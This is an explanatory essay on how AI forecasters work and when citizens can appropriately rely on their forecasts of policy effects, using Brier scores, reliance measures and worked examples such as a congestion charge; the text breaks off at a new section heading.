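# Can citizens appropriately rely on AI forecasts when judging public policy?

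## What an AI policy forecast is and how it could reach the public

AI forecasting means using artificial intelligence to estimate the probability of future events, such as a bill passing or unemployment rising by a given date. An *AI forecaster* is a system that does this. It is usually a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) with tools for searching the web and combining several answers into one.

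AI forecasting takes its questions and scoring from research on human forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 28,000 predictions from almost 300 experts and found that most did only slightly better than chance, as Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* recounts. In 2010 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, decided to sponsor a tournament to find better methods. Such work identified a few people, known as *superforecasters*, who did far better than the rest in tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. By July 2026 AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of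 both, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Citizens judge policies partly by their likely effects, but hardly anyone has time to work these out for every tax or school rule, so AI forecasts have an obvious use. It is less obvious whether a citizen would be right to change her mind or her vote because of one.

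### From a citizen's question to a forecasting question

Suppose a city council proposes to charge drivers £10 a day to enter the centre. A resident who will vote in the next council election is tired of the traffic but does not want to pay, and she asks an AI forecaster whether the charge will work.

Nobody can put a probability on that as it stands, because "work" might mean faster buses, cleaner air or more money for the council. She has to turn it into something with a definite answer, for instance: will the council's road counters record at least 10% fewer vehicles entering the centre in 2028 than in 2026? Now there is a quantity, a date and a record that settles the matter. Forecasters call the last part the resolution rule. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the task as estimating

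P(Z = 1 | I_t), with t earlier than τ,

where Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, I_t is the information available when the forecaster answers, and τ is the date on which the question resolves.

That formula leaves out the charge. Traffic might fall by a tenth because fuel prices doubled, so the resident needs to know which kind of forecast she is getting. An *event forecast* gives the probability that traffic will fall by a tenth, with no condition attached. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of that fall in futures in which the council adopts the charge. A *causal forecast* estimates how much adopting the charge would itself change traffic. Conditional and causal forecasts can diverge, because the futures in which a council adopts a charge may differ from the others in other ways too.

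Customers can already ask for all of these. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the AI forecasting start-ups FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic offer conditional questions. FutureSearch added an explicitly causal option in July 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander sent the firm a draft of Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which complained about the difference between conditional and causal questions.

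### Scoring a forecaster

If the forecaster gives a 30% chance that traffic will fall by a tenth and it does, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen quite often. Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. One test is *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen.

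Calibration alone is a weak test. If one bill in ten becomes law, a forecaster who gives every bill a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help readers tell which bills will pass. A good forecaster also gives probabilities further from the average when the evidence allows it, which statisticians call sharpness.

The *Brier score* takes account of both. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

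Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better, and a perfect score is 0. Here are two invented forecasters, Anna and Ben, on the same three events.

| Event | Outcome | Anna said | Anna's squared gap | Ben said | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament passes a housing bill by June | 1 | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Inflation falls below 2% by December | 0 | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.16 |
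| The government calls an early election | 0 | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.22** | | **0.11** |

Anna came closer than Ben on the bill and the election, but her overall score is worse because squaring the errors gives heavy weight to her confident mistake on inflation. Her score is only slightly better than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% to every question. If she had said 50% on inflation alone, she would have scored 0.09 and beaten Ben. Since changing one answer can reverse the ranking, three events are weak evidence of who is the better forecaster.

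Squaring the gap also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but announces p. The squared gap she should expect is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and she can't change it. The first is smallest when p equals q, so she gets the best expected score by announcing her actual belief. Exaggerating to look decisive or hedging to look careful worsens her expected score. Scores that reward honest reporting in this way are called *proper*, and Xu and colleagues treat them as the standard for judging probability forecasts.

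A Brier score means little unless readers know how hard the questions were. Someone who predicted every day that the sun would rise would earn a nearly perfect score. Forecasting sites and benchmarks therefore compare people and machines on the same questions or adjust scores for difficulty.

### How an AI forecaster works

An ordinary chatbot will give a probability in one step when asked. The specialised systems put the same kind of model inside a *scaffold*, a program that guides it through longer research with prompts, tools and advice about when to start helper processes, known as subagents. Xu and colleagues describe the core of such a system as a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a search or a calculation, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the material so far. This repeats until the model stops and gives a probability.

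The resident's question could pass through the following steps.

1. **Sharpening the question.** The system replaces "will it work?" with the question about the road counters, and ideally checks the new wording with her.
2. **Sub-questions.** It splits the problem into parts. How many drivers would be exempt? Could a court or the national government block the charge? What would drivers do instead?
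3. **Search.** It writes queries for each part, collects documents and throws out the stale and irrelevant ones. The system from Cassi AI that led ForecastBench in July 2026 filters its material in this way, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports.
4. **Base rates.** It looks for the frequency of similar events in the past: of the cities that brought in such a charge, in how many did traffic fall by a tenth within two years? That share is the starting point, and the particulars of this city move the estimate up or down.
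5. **Several runs.** The same model can give different answers to the same question on different occasions, and different models have different blind spots, so the system produces several forecasts. Say that five runs, all on the assumption that the council adopts the charge, give 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 90%.
6. **Aggregation.** It combines them. The average is 64%. The median is 60%, which gives less weight to the stray 90%. Cassi's system has another language model analyse the reasoning behind the separate forecasts and write the final one.
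7. **Recalibration.** It corrects for known habits. If events that the system gave 60% in the past happened only 55% of the time, it reports 55%.

If the system is run again on the assumption that the council drops the plan, it might give 15%. The resident can see from these invented figures that a fall of a tenth is more likely than not with the charge and unlikely without it. She would be justified in treating the 40-point gap as the effect of the charge only if the futures with the charge and those without it were otherwise alike.

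Not every system has all seven steps. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe FiveThirtyNine, a simpler system they built at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, using OpenAI's model GPT-4o. They used a long prompt to have the model search for news and opinion articles, summarise the main facts, list reasons for and against the event, and weigh them. The model then adjusted for news outlets' tendency to favour negative and sensational stories, gave a tentative probability, checked it and gave a final one. It gave Trump a 52% chance of winning the 2024 election.

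FiveThirtyNine's makers list limits that matter to anyone who would use such a tool on policy. The tool could not reject nonsensical questions and would return a probability anyway. It did badly on very recent events because the model's training had ended months earlier. For example, it treated Joe Biden as still a candidate unless its searches turned up the news that he had withdrawn. Its probabilities were also sometimes inconsistent with one another.

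Later developers have added much to this. According to the Hindustan Times, the best systems use models from several firms, which investigate different parts of a question and debate the answer. Mantic gives its system data from behind paywalls, and Preseen has been trying to score news pundits on their records to decide whose views to count. Developers can also test a system on past events, which is impossible with human forecasters because they can't forget how things turned out. They give the system a snapshot of the information available before the event and ask for a forecast, then change the instructions and ask again to see which instructions would have done better.

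### A worked case: the common cold

Alexander tried one of these systems in July 2026. A group of Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as colds, and he asked FutureSearch's forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After two minutes, the system had started three subagents and gone through 16 websites. It returned an estimate of 7% after five minutes, with 212 sources, and the forecast cost him 8 dollars.

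The explanation that came with the forecast, as Astral Codex Ten reproduces it, listed several obstacles that would all have to be overcome. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work on vaccines had failed. The project planned to have a product on the market in five to seven years or later, which left little time for trials, approval and mass use. People might not bother with a daily nasal spray against a mild illness. The United States also does not routinely count colds across the population, so even a real fall by half would be hard to demonstrate.

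The 7% is the chance that the question resolves "yes", and because colds are hard to count, it partly reflects doubt about the counting. The chance that someone's grandchildren will catch fewer colds could be higher. The figure is also an event forecast, so it doesn't show how much the project itself adds to the chance, which a donor would want to know. The project could account for nearly all of the 7% or hardly any of it.

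Alexander looked for second opinions. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, because if the answers had been 7%, 40% and 80%, at least two of them would have been badly off. But it is weaker evidence of accuracy than the outcome, which won't be known until 2040. Two language models and a careful human who read much the same public material can also make a *shared error*, a mistake that several people or systems make because they draw on the same source.

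Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks to answer such a question and charged tens of thousands of dollars, which is why only a few institutions consult them. When he wrote, FutureSearch was open to the public and gave new users some free credit. Hanania reports in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* that the forecasting site Metaculus has since released Autocast, a tool that gives people forecasts on almost any question they choose.

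### Proposals for advising the public

Because most people will never open an account with a forecasting company, Phan and colleagues propose putting forecasts in services people already use. Chatbots and personal assistants would draw on an AI forecaster when a user faced a decision, and social media and news sites would show a probability beside a post or story. They hope that forecasts, like Wikipedia or Community Notes (the corrections that X users attach to posts), would act as a neutral third party and calm arguments between extremes somewhat. They also warn that people may accept AI forecasts too readily, and that a published forecast can help to bring about what it predicts.

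Their example of a news forecast is the chance that the governor of California would sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill. That might interest a reader, but it would not help her decide whether the bill was good, because she would need to know what the law would do once in force. A forecast about a bill's politics is easier to supply because the question resolves within weeks and the forecaster can be scored. A news site that added the forecasts it could most easily check would therefore have many about political outcomes and few about the effects of policies.

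Alexander suggests that AI systems forecast the consequences of political choices. Companies train their chatbots to avoid opinions on contested questions, which he thinks is mostly wise but a pity when the models might have something useful to contribute. He sees forecasting as a middle ground between opinion and fact, because a developer can defend a method for answering contested questions by its record on questions whose answers are known. If a voter asks how to vote in a presidential election, he thinks the system should describe what the world might look like under each candidate and help her work out which she prefers, without naming a candidate to vote for. A forecast of a recession under one candidate and a boom under the other might decide her vote.

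Estimating a policy's consequences and judging them are not entirely separate tasks, attractive as it is to give the first to the machine and the second to the voter. Thousands of things would differ between two presidencies, and somebody or something has to choose the dozen that go into the description. Two summaries could both consist of well-calibrated forecasts and still push a voter in opposite directions if one led with growth and the other with deportations. Alexander worries about bias in the forecasts themselves, whether from a company, a government or the training data. His remedy is prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Many AI forecasters would bet against one another, and a citizen could use the market's figure without trusting any single firm.

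The researcher Carl Shulman described the most ambitious version in a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He was talking about AI systems far better than those of the time, which he said were not yet very good at forecasting. With such advisers, he argues, a voter could ask whether she would be better off in four years, by her own standards, under one party than under another. The advice would be better still if it separated what a government had caused from events outside its control, so that voters would blame a government for a poor response to a hurricane but not for the hurricane itself.

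Shulman says that AI advice could have "an absolutely enormous political effect" even if only 5% of voters took it seriously and voted by it. The arithmetic supports him for close elections. If those voters had been evenly split between two parties and all moved to one, the gap between the parties would shift by five percentage points, whether or not the advice was correct.

Shulman expects the advice to influence politicians as well. In his extended example, COVID-19, a minister who wanted to spend heavily on untested vaccines could have cited the forecast of a trusted public system, "HonestGPT", and taken less of the blame if the vaccines failed. Ignoring such a forecast would have drawn more blame, because anyone could have looked it up. Newspapers, which now report that one side claims something and the other denies it, could add a "truth-tracking AI" assessment of the claim.

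Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised three objections. Some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments, however clever the adviser. People have distrusted sources with excellent records before. And politics is a contest for power, in which some participants might use good forecasts to do harm. Shulman replied that some people already forecast political and social events better than others, so forecasting them is a skill, and that leaders who want results have their own reasons to listen even if the public does not. He was less sure about sabotage, but thinks it benefits the saboteurs mainly when voters blame the wrong people, and that better information would make this rarer.

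Shulman himself says that all of this depends on people being able to verify that the adviser is honest, or having somebody they trust do it for them. Most voters could not understand a model's source code, so he wants each political camp to have people it trusts among those who build and audit the systems. If rival camps separately trained models for accuracy and those models gave the same answers, even an inattentive citizen would have some reason to believe them. No such arrangement existed when he spoke.

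### What voters and governments already use

People already consult chatbots about politics. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults, conducted in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Among those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to look into current affairs or political issues before the vote, equivalent to about 13% of eligible voters. When asked where they got their political information, 9% named chatbots.

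By 2026 that last figure had roughly doubled. For *How AI is shaping elections*, Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen put the same question to 2,137 British adults, and 20.3% named chatbots. The growth is approximate because the two samples were different. Opinium's *AI, elections and online misinformation* presents a poll of 2,005 adults taken just before the local and devolved elections of May 2026. A similar share, one in five, had used a chatbot or an AI search service to find out about those elections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*.

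Fewer people use AI to help decide how to vote. In the survey by Yousefi and colleagues, 4.5% said they had done so, and 14.1% were open to it in future. *From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in Scotland in the week before the parliamentary election of May 2026. It found that 7% of respondents, and 13% of those aged 16 to 24, had used a chatbot to help decide how to vote, while 71% of all respondents had never used one for anything to do with the election. The overall shares of 4.5% and 7% are close to Shulman's 5%, but his figure concerns switching parties on a chatbot's advice, which goes much further than asking for help.

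Voters mostly seem to want facts from these systems. Yousefi and colleagues found that the most common political uses were checking a claim, often one from social media, and reading up on an issue. But Local Government Lawyer reports that the think tank Demos tested five services on a single day of the Scottish campaign and found factual errors in 34.1% of the responses. The errors included a wrong election date and an invented expenses scandal. Voters can't check a forecast of what a congestion charge will have done by 2028 the way they can look up an election date.

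Governments used human forecasters before they turned to AI. The British government has run an internal forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, since 2020. By early 2023, 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts in it, according to Arc Digital. About 200 took part regularly, and 30 to 40 questions were open at a time, though an AI system that answers in five minutes need not be limited to that number. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in The Straits Times, reports that Mantic has now worked for the British government too, and that it supplies a large American company with scenarios of how regulation in its industry may develop. Such forecasts can shape a policy long before anyone votes on it, and citizens will usually hear of one only if a minister decides to quote it.

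## What it means to rely on a forecast appropriately

The resident asked the AI forecaster about the congestion charge, and it gave a 55% chance that traffic entering the centre will fall by a tenth if the council adopts the charge. Before asking, she would have said 25%. *Reliance* means letting a forecast change what one believes, how one votes or what one does. She relies on this one if it leads her to raise her estimate or to vote for a councillor who backs the charge.

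Reliance comes in degrees. If she goes all the way to 55%, she *defers*, which means that the forecaster's estimate replaces her own. If she moves to 40%, she is using the forecast as evidence, alongside what she knows about the city and what her neighbours tell her. Psychologists express the degree as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

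Moving from 25% to 40% gives 15/30, or one half. Deferring gives 1, and ignoring the forecast gives 0. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) similarly distinguishes delegation, where a user accepts an AI system's output as it stands, from consultation, where she takes suggestions from it but makes the decision herself.

Trust, unlike reliance, is an attitude. It is roughly a person's expectation that someone or something will help them when the outcome is uncertain and they could be hurt. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust her bank's adviser but decides that following the advice is still her best option. She could also trust an adviser in general but reject one piece of advice. Reliance also depends on time pressure, the risks and people's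 confidence in their own judgement, which is why *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting an AI system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Questionnaire scores therefore account for only about 18% of the variation in how much people followed the advice. A poll showing that most voters distrust AI forecasts would be a poor guide to how many voters act on them.

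### Too much, too little, and bad luck

A citizen relies on a forecast appropriately when the weight she gives it fits both how reliable it is and how good her reasons are for thinking it reliable. Someone who follows an excellent forecaster because she likes its name will often have accurate beliefs, but she would have followed a bad forecaster with an appealing name just as readily. *Over-reliance* is giving a forecast more weight than is warranted, and *under-reliance* is giving it less.

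People can over-rely on a sound forecast. If a resident hears that a charge has a 55% chance of working and tells her neighbours that it will work, she is treating the forecast as more certain than it is. She can also under-rely on a forecast, for instance by dismissing a well-tested one of next month's inflation because prices at her local shop haven't moved.

Many researchers use a simpler definition, in which people rely on an AI system appropriately if they follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and gives two reasons against it. First, it judges a choice by a result that is known only later, but a patient who chose the best doctor in the world did not choose badly just because the outcome was unlucky. Second, it can give opposite verdicts on identical cases. Suppose two people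 with the same finances apply for loans, and an AI system predicts that both will repay. If only one repays, then by this definition the bank was right to rely on the system for that applicant and wrong to rely on it for the other, though nobody could have told them apart.

Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, which is appropriate when a person follows the AI system on the questions where she should expect it to do better than she would. What she should expect depends on what she knows, which might be only the system's past record, or might also include something about the case at hand or which way the system tends to err. For example, if it rarely predicts disasters that don't happen but often misses ones that do, she can accept its warnings and look harder at its predictions that no disaster will happen.

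If the resident votes for the charge because of the 55% forecast and traffic does not fall, she was not necessarily wrong to rely on the forecast, which implied a 45% chance of this outcome. The miss is still evidence about the forecaster, and its strength depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose she was 90% sure that the forecaster was well calibrated and thought there was a 10% chance that it was worthless, meaning that the event would happen half the time whatever probability it gave. By Bayes' rule, a miss on a 55% forecast should lower her confidence that the forecaster is well calibrated from 90% to 89%. A miss on a 95% forecast should lower it from 90% to 47%.

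### Measuring reliance

Much of the research on appropriate reliance goes back to Lee and See's 2004 work on automation. According to Schemmer and colleagues, Lee and See held that trust in a machine should match what the machine can do, and called such trust calibrated. (This differs from the calibration of a forecaster's probabilities.) Too much trust, or over-trust, can lead to misuse, while too little, or distrust, can lead to disuse, where people don't use a machine that would help them.

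This general warning is useful, but it concerns an attitude towards a system as a whole. A citizen could have the right amount of trust in an AI forecaster for its overall record and still follow it on the wrong questions. Schemmer and colleagues therefore measure behaviour case by case. A person answers a question, sees the AI system's answer and then gives a final answer. If she and the system agree at the start, nobody can tell whether she relied on it or on herself, so only initial disagreements count. On a yes/no question, a disagreement can end in four ways.

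| Her first answer | AI's answer | Her final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on herself |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Two rates measure whether people rely on an AI's answers appropriately. Correct switching is how often a person changes to the AI's answer when their own was wrong and the AI's was right. Correct refusal is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on switching and 0% on refusal, and someone who never switches scores the reverse.

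Schemmer and colleagues tested this with 200 people, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched correctly 30% of the time and refused correctly 72% of the time. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the verdict switched correctly 39% of the time, a difference on the border of statistical significance, and refused correctly about as often as the first group. Average trust in the AI was almost the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the difference in behaviour.

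The researchers interpreted the 30% as severe under-reliance. But they had chosen the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, while participants judging alone were right on about 55%. Participants who could not tell the AI's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones had no reason to defer to it, and by Fok and Weld's standard many of them relied on it sensibly.

Schemmer and colleagues also propose a standard, which people meet if they do better with the AI's help than either they or the AI would alone. This is reasonable for a radiologist who reads scans alongside a machine, but too strict for a citizen. If she adopts every answer from an AI that forecasts far better than she does, she does only as well as the AI, so she doesn't meet the standard even though she may have made the best choice open to her.

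Researchers still have no agreed measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies. Ten used the simple standard of following the AI when it is right, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a third, which looks at how far the AI's advice dominates the person who receives it. These approaches can give the same behaviour conflicting labels. Changing a wrong answer to the AI's right one is "appropriate reliance" under the first approach, "correct AI reliance" under the second and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third.

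Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from how an ideally rational person would use the same information. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she goes with the AI when the two of them disagree:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her first answer)

The appropriate level is the one that the ideally rational person would show. Anyone above it over-relies, and anyone below it under-relies.

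An invented case shows why the reliance level alone isn't enough. Clara and David disagree with an AI forecaster on the same ten yes/no questions. The forecaster is right on the six about national politics, and Clara and David are right on the four about their own town. A rational person who knew about this pattern would follow the forecaster only on the national questions, for a reliance level of 60%, and get all ten right. Clara also follows the forecaster six times, but on three national questions and three local ones, so she gets only four right. David follows it every time and gets six right. He does better than Clara even though her reliance level is perfect and his is far too high.

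Guo and colleagues separate the two kinds of mistake. *Reliance loss* is what a person loses by following the AI too often or too seldom, even if she picks the best occasions to follow it. *Discrimination loss* is what she loses by picking the wrong occasions. David loses four questions, all through reliance, and Clara loses six, all through discrimination.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that used questions from the American law school admission test. They found that participants had followed the AI somewhat too often but lost little by it. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, as Clara did, so telling them to trust AI less would hardly have helped. In an experiment on hotel reviews, by contrast, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideally rational person would have gained very little by also considering the participants'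 answers. Whether a citizen should try to be selective or simply defer therefore depends on how often she knows something that the forecaster doesn't.

All these measures need a list of right answers, which researchers have in an experiment. A citizen judging a policy usually has to decide years before anyone knows the answer. A forecast of 55% also isn't right or wrong in the way that "this review is fake" is.

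### When to act on a warning

Some forecasts are *warnings*, forecasts of harm given so that people can prevent or reduce it. Suppose a council plans to build houses near a river, and an AI forecaster gives a 15% chance that the houses will flood unless the council also pays for drainage. The drainage would cost 10 and prevent damage of 100, in any unit of money. A resident deciding whether to support the spending might think the money would probably be wasted, because a flood is unlikely.

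The way to settle it is to compare the two expected costs. Call the cost of acting C, the loss that acting would avoid L, and the probability of the harm without action p. If the council acts, it pays C whatever happens. If it does nothing, it should expect to lose p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L.

Here C/L is 10/100, so any probability of flooding above 10% justifies the drainage, including 15%. If 100 councils faced the same choice and none acted, about 15 would suffer floods and they would lose 1,500 between them. If they all acted, they would spend 1,000, saving 500 even though about 85 of the 100 warnings would be *false alarms*, where the houses would have stayed dry anyway. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) uses the same rule for someone deciding whether to invest in a project. It sets the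 payoff from success to 1, so she should invest when the probability of success is at least the cost.

L is only the part of the loss that acting would avoid. If the drainage would prevent half the damage, L is 50, the threshold rises to 20%, and a 15% warning no longer justifies the expense. Applying the rule therefore requires a causal forecast of what the drainage would do, as well as the probability of a flood. That probability also has to be calibrated. If L is 100 and houses given a 15% chance of flooding flood only 5% of the time, 100 councils that all build drainage spend 1,000 to avoid damage of 500. The rule also leaves out any effect a false alarm has on how people respond to the next warning.

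Because C and L differ from person to person, two people can rely on a forecast equally and act differently. A homeowner by the river has more to lose than a tenant who could move out, and a household that a flood would bankrupt should include the bankruptcy in L as well as the repairs. A citizen who hears a warning and does nothing may fully believe it but act only if the probability of a flood is at least 30%. Researchers who measured her reliance only by whether she acted would wrongly conclude that she had ignored the forecast.

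### When to override the forecaster

Following a forecaster most of the time and overruling it when it seems wrong can easily do more harm than good, even for someone who is good at spotting its mistakes. This plan is still more natural than deferring to the forecaster on everything, which few people would do.

Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. A citizen overrides 20 of the answers, 8 of which were wrong. The adviser's error rate is 20% overall but 40% on the answers she overrode, so she is twice as good at finding errors as someone choosing at random. But her overrides correct 8 answers and spoil 12, which leaves her with 76 right answers, four fewer than if she had accepted them all.

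The result for other citizens who override 20 answers depends on how many of those were wrong.

| Of the 20 answers she overrides, the adviser was wrong on | And right on | Her final score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (what random choice would give) | 16 | 68 |
| 8 | 12 | 76 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 12 | 8 | 84 |
| 20 | 0 | 100 |

In general, if she overrides k answers and a share e of them were wrong, her score changes by k × e − k × (1 − e), which is k(2e − 1). This is positive only when e is more than one half, so overriding helps only on questions where the adviser is wrong more than half the time. It isn't enough for her to suspect that the adviser is less reliable than usual. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the related result that if an adviser does better than chance, someone who can't tell its right advice from its wrong advice will never, on average, beat it by overriding it.

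This condition is harder to meet when the adviser is more accurate. If the adviser is right 60% of the time, its error rate among the answers she overrides must be above 50%, only slightly higher than its overall rate of 40%. If it is right 95% of the time, its error rate among those answers must be more than ten times its overall rate of 5%.

The citizen in the example also caught 8 of the adviser's 20 errors, or 40%. Participants in an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) overrode about the same share of wrong advice. The citizen might well feel pleased with her record, because she can recount the errors she caught but may never notice the times she overrode correct advice.

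Grading her answers one at a time doesn't settle whether she relied too much or too little. She made 24 mistakes, accepting 12 wrong answers and overruling 12 right ones. By the simple definition, she over-relied as often as she under-relied, yet she would have done better by always following the adviser. Guo and colleagues point out that this contradiction has appeared in real experiments. People working with an AI system did worse than the system alone, which suggests that they relied on it too little, but most of their losses came from accepting its wrong answers, which the simple definition counts as over-reliance.

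Because the forecast is a probability, she can also adjust it part of the way toward her own view. If she thinks the forecaster has missed something about her city, she can go from 55% to 45% instead of all the way back to 25%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the average of two forecasts never scores worse than the average of their scores. If traffic does fall by a tenth, her 25% scores 0.56 and the forecaster's 55% scores 0.20, which average 0.38, while the midpoint of 40% scores 0.36. Averaging protects her from the worst of her own errors, but 0.36 is still much worse than the forecaster's score, so averaging is a poor habit when one side is much more accurate.

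### The argument for relying on AI forecasts

A citizen would be right to defer to an AI forecaster on a question about policy if four things were true:

1. The forecaster is more accurate than she is on this question.
2. She has good grounds to believe so.
3. The question is one of fact, not of values.
4. Deferring does not cost her more over time than it gains.

If an AI forecaster is more accurate than a citizen, she will on average be closer to the truth by following it. Her grounds for believing it is more accurate distinguish her from someone who follows a good forecaster by luck. If the question is one of values, she wants more than to be closer to the truth, and relying on the forecaster for a good answer today might not be worth it if doing so makes her worse at judging later.

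The argument is for deference, the strongest form of reliance. If one of its premises is only partly true, a citizen may still have reason to use the forecast as evidence. For example, if she and the forecaster are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, she will usually do best by averaging her own estimate with the forecast.

**Accuracy on this question.** A forecaster's record comes from other questions, so it may not show how accurate the forecaster is on this one. An AI system could be excellent at forecasting elections and interest rates but poor at forecasting traffic in a medium-sized city. Fok and Weld compare this to a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but gets snowy landscapes wrong, so experienced photographers override it when there is snow. The resident might know that the council will close the ring road for repairs in 2028, which would ruin any comparison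 of traffic before and after. By the overriding rule, she should overrule a yes/no answer only if, given what she knows, the forecaster is more likely wrong than right. She can also tell the forecaster about the closure and ask again, so that she doesn't have to work out its effect herself.

**Good grounds.** People often have poor grounds for their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people use a simulated AI system for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures, and set its accuracy separately for each task. Participants carried their opinion of the system from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. As participants saw how well it did, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half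 as much as Bayes' rule requires. Whether they accepted its answers depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was. If citizens do the same, someone whose chatbot writes good letters may expect it to be good at forecasting the effects of a rent cap, and it could be years before she sees any evidence to the contrary.

Byun and Wilder show that uncertainty about a forecaster's quality is a problem even for a perfectly rational person. If she knew exactly how its errors related to her own, she could gain from any new information it offered. If she does not, she may want a rule for using its forecasts that improves on her own judgement in every situation she considers possible. In their model, she can have one as long as

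γ < δ × (noise in her own estimates / total variation in her own estimates).

Here γ is the largest covariance she thinks possible between her errors and the forecaster's, which measures how far they might go wrong together. It is unrelated to Guo and colleagues' reliance level. δ is the smallest covariance she thinks possible between the forecasts and the truth. If the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend to run in opposite directions, the condition holds whenever she is sure that the forecasts carry at least some signal. But Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and language models' errors tended to run in the same direction, both on forecasting questions and when predicting social science results. Telling the models to look for factors that others might have missed reduced this tendency but did not reliably remove it.

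This matters most for a well-informed person who has read the same sources as the model. It matters less for a citizen who knows little about a policy, because her own estimates are mostly noise, so the fraction on the right is close to 1 and the condition is easier to meet. The standard is also demanding, because it requires a gain in every case she considers possible. People reasonably follow doctors and weather forecasts without that guarantee.

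Whether traffic will fall by a tenth is a question of fact, but whether that would be worth £10 a day to a nurse who drives to work is partly a question of values, and no record of accurate forecasts qualifies an AI to settle it. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from psychologists who study groups. The psychologists used a scale that runs from tasks with an answer that one group member can demonstrate to the others, such as a mathematical puzzle, to tasks that call for an evaluative or aesthetic judgement.

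The objection is that most policy questions lie between the two. In the rule for warnings, the forecaster supplies the probability p, but the loss L depends on which losses count and how much. A council that counts damage to buildings but not the distress of families who lose their homes will get a lower L, and therefore a higher threshold, even with the same forecast. So the resident may be right to defer to the system on the chance of a flood but not on whether to build the drainage, even if it gives both answers in one reply.

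A citizen who always defers to AI forecasts gets no practice in forecasting, and over time she may lose the ability to notice when a forecast is absurd. The approach that judges reliance by how much the machine dominates a person's decisions grew out of this kind of worry. According to Raees and Papangelis, a machine's influence can help people avoid mistakes and still lead them into a more subservient role, in which they leave their decisions to it. Supporters of this approach can therefore describe deference that leads to a good answer as "beneficial over-reliance" without contradicting themselves.

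She loses little by falling out of practice if the forecaster stays better than she would ever have been, but if it gets worse, or its owner begins to bias its answers, she will need the skill she has lost. Her deference can also harm others. One resident who defers to a wrong forecast bases one vote in the council election on a mistake, but when half the city defers to the same forecaster, its mistake becomes a *shared error* and can decide the election.

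## How accurate AI forecasts of public events are

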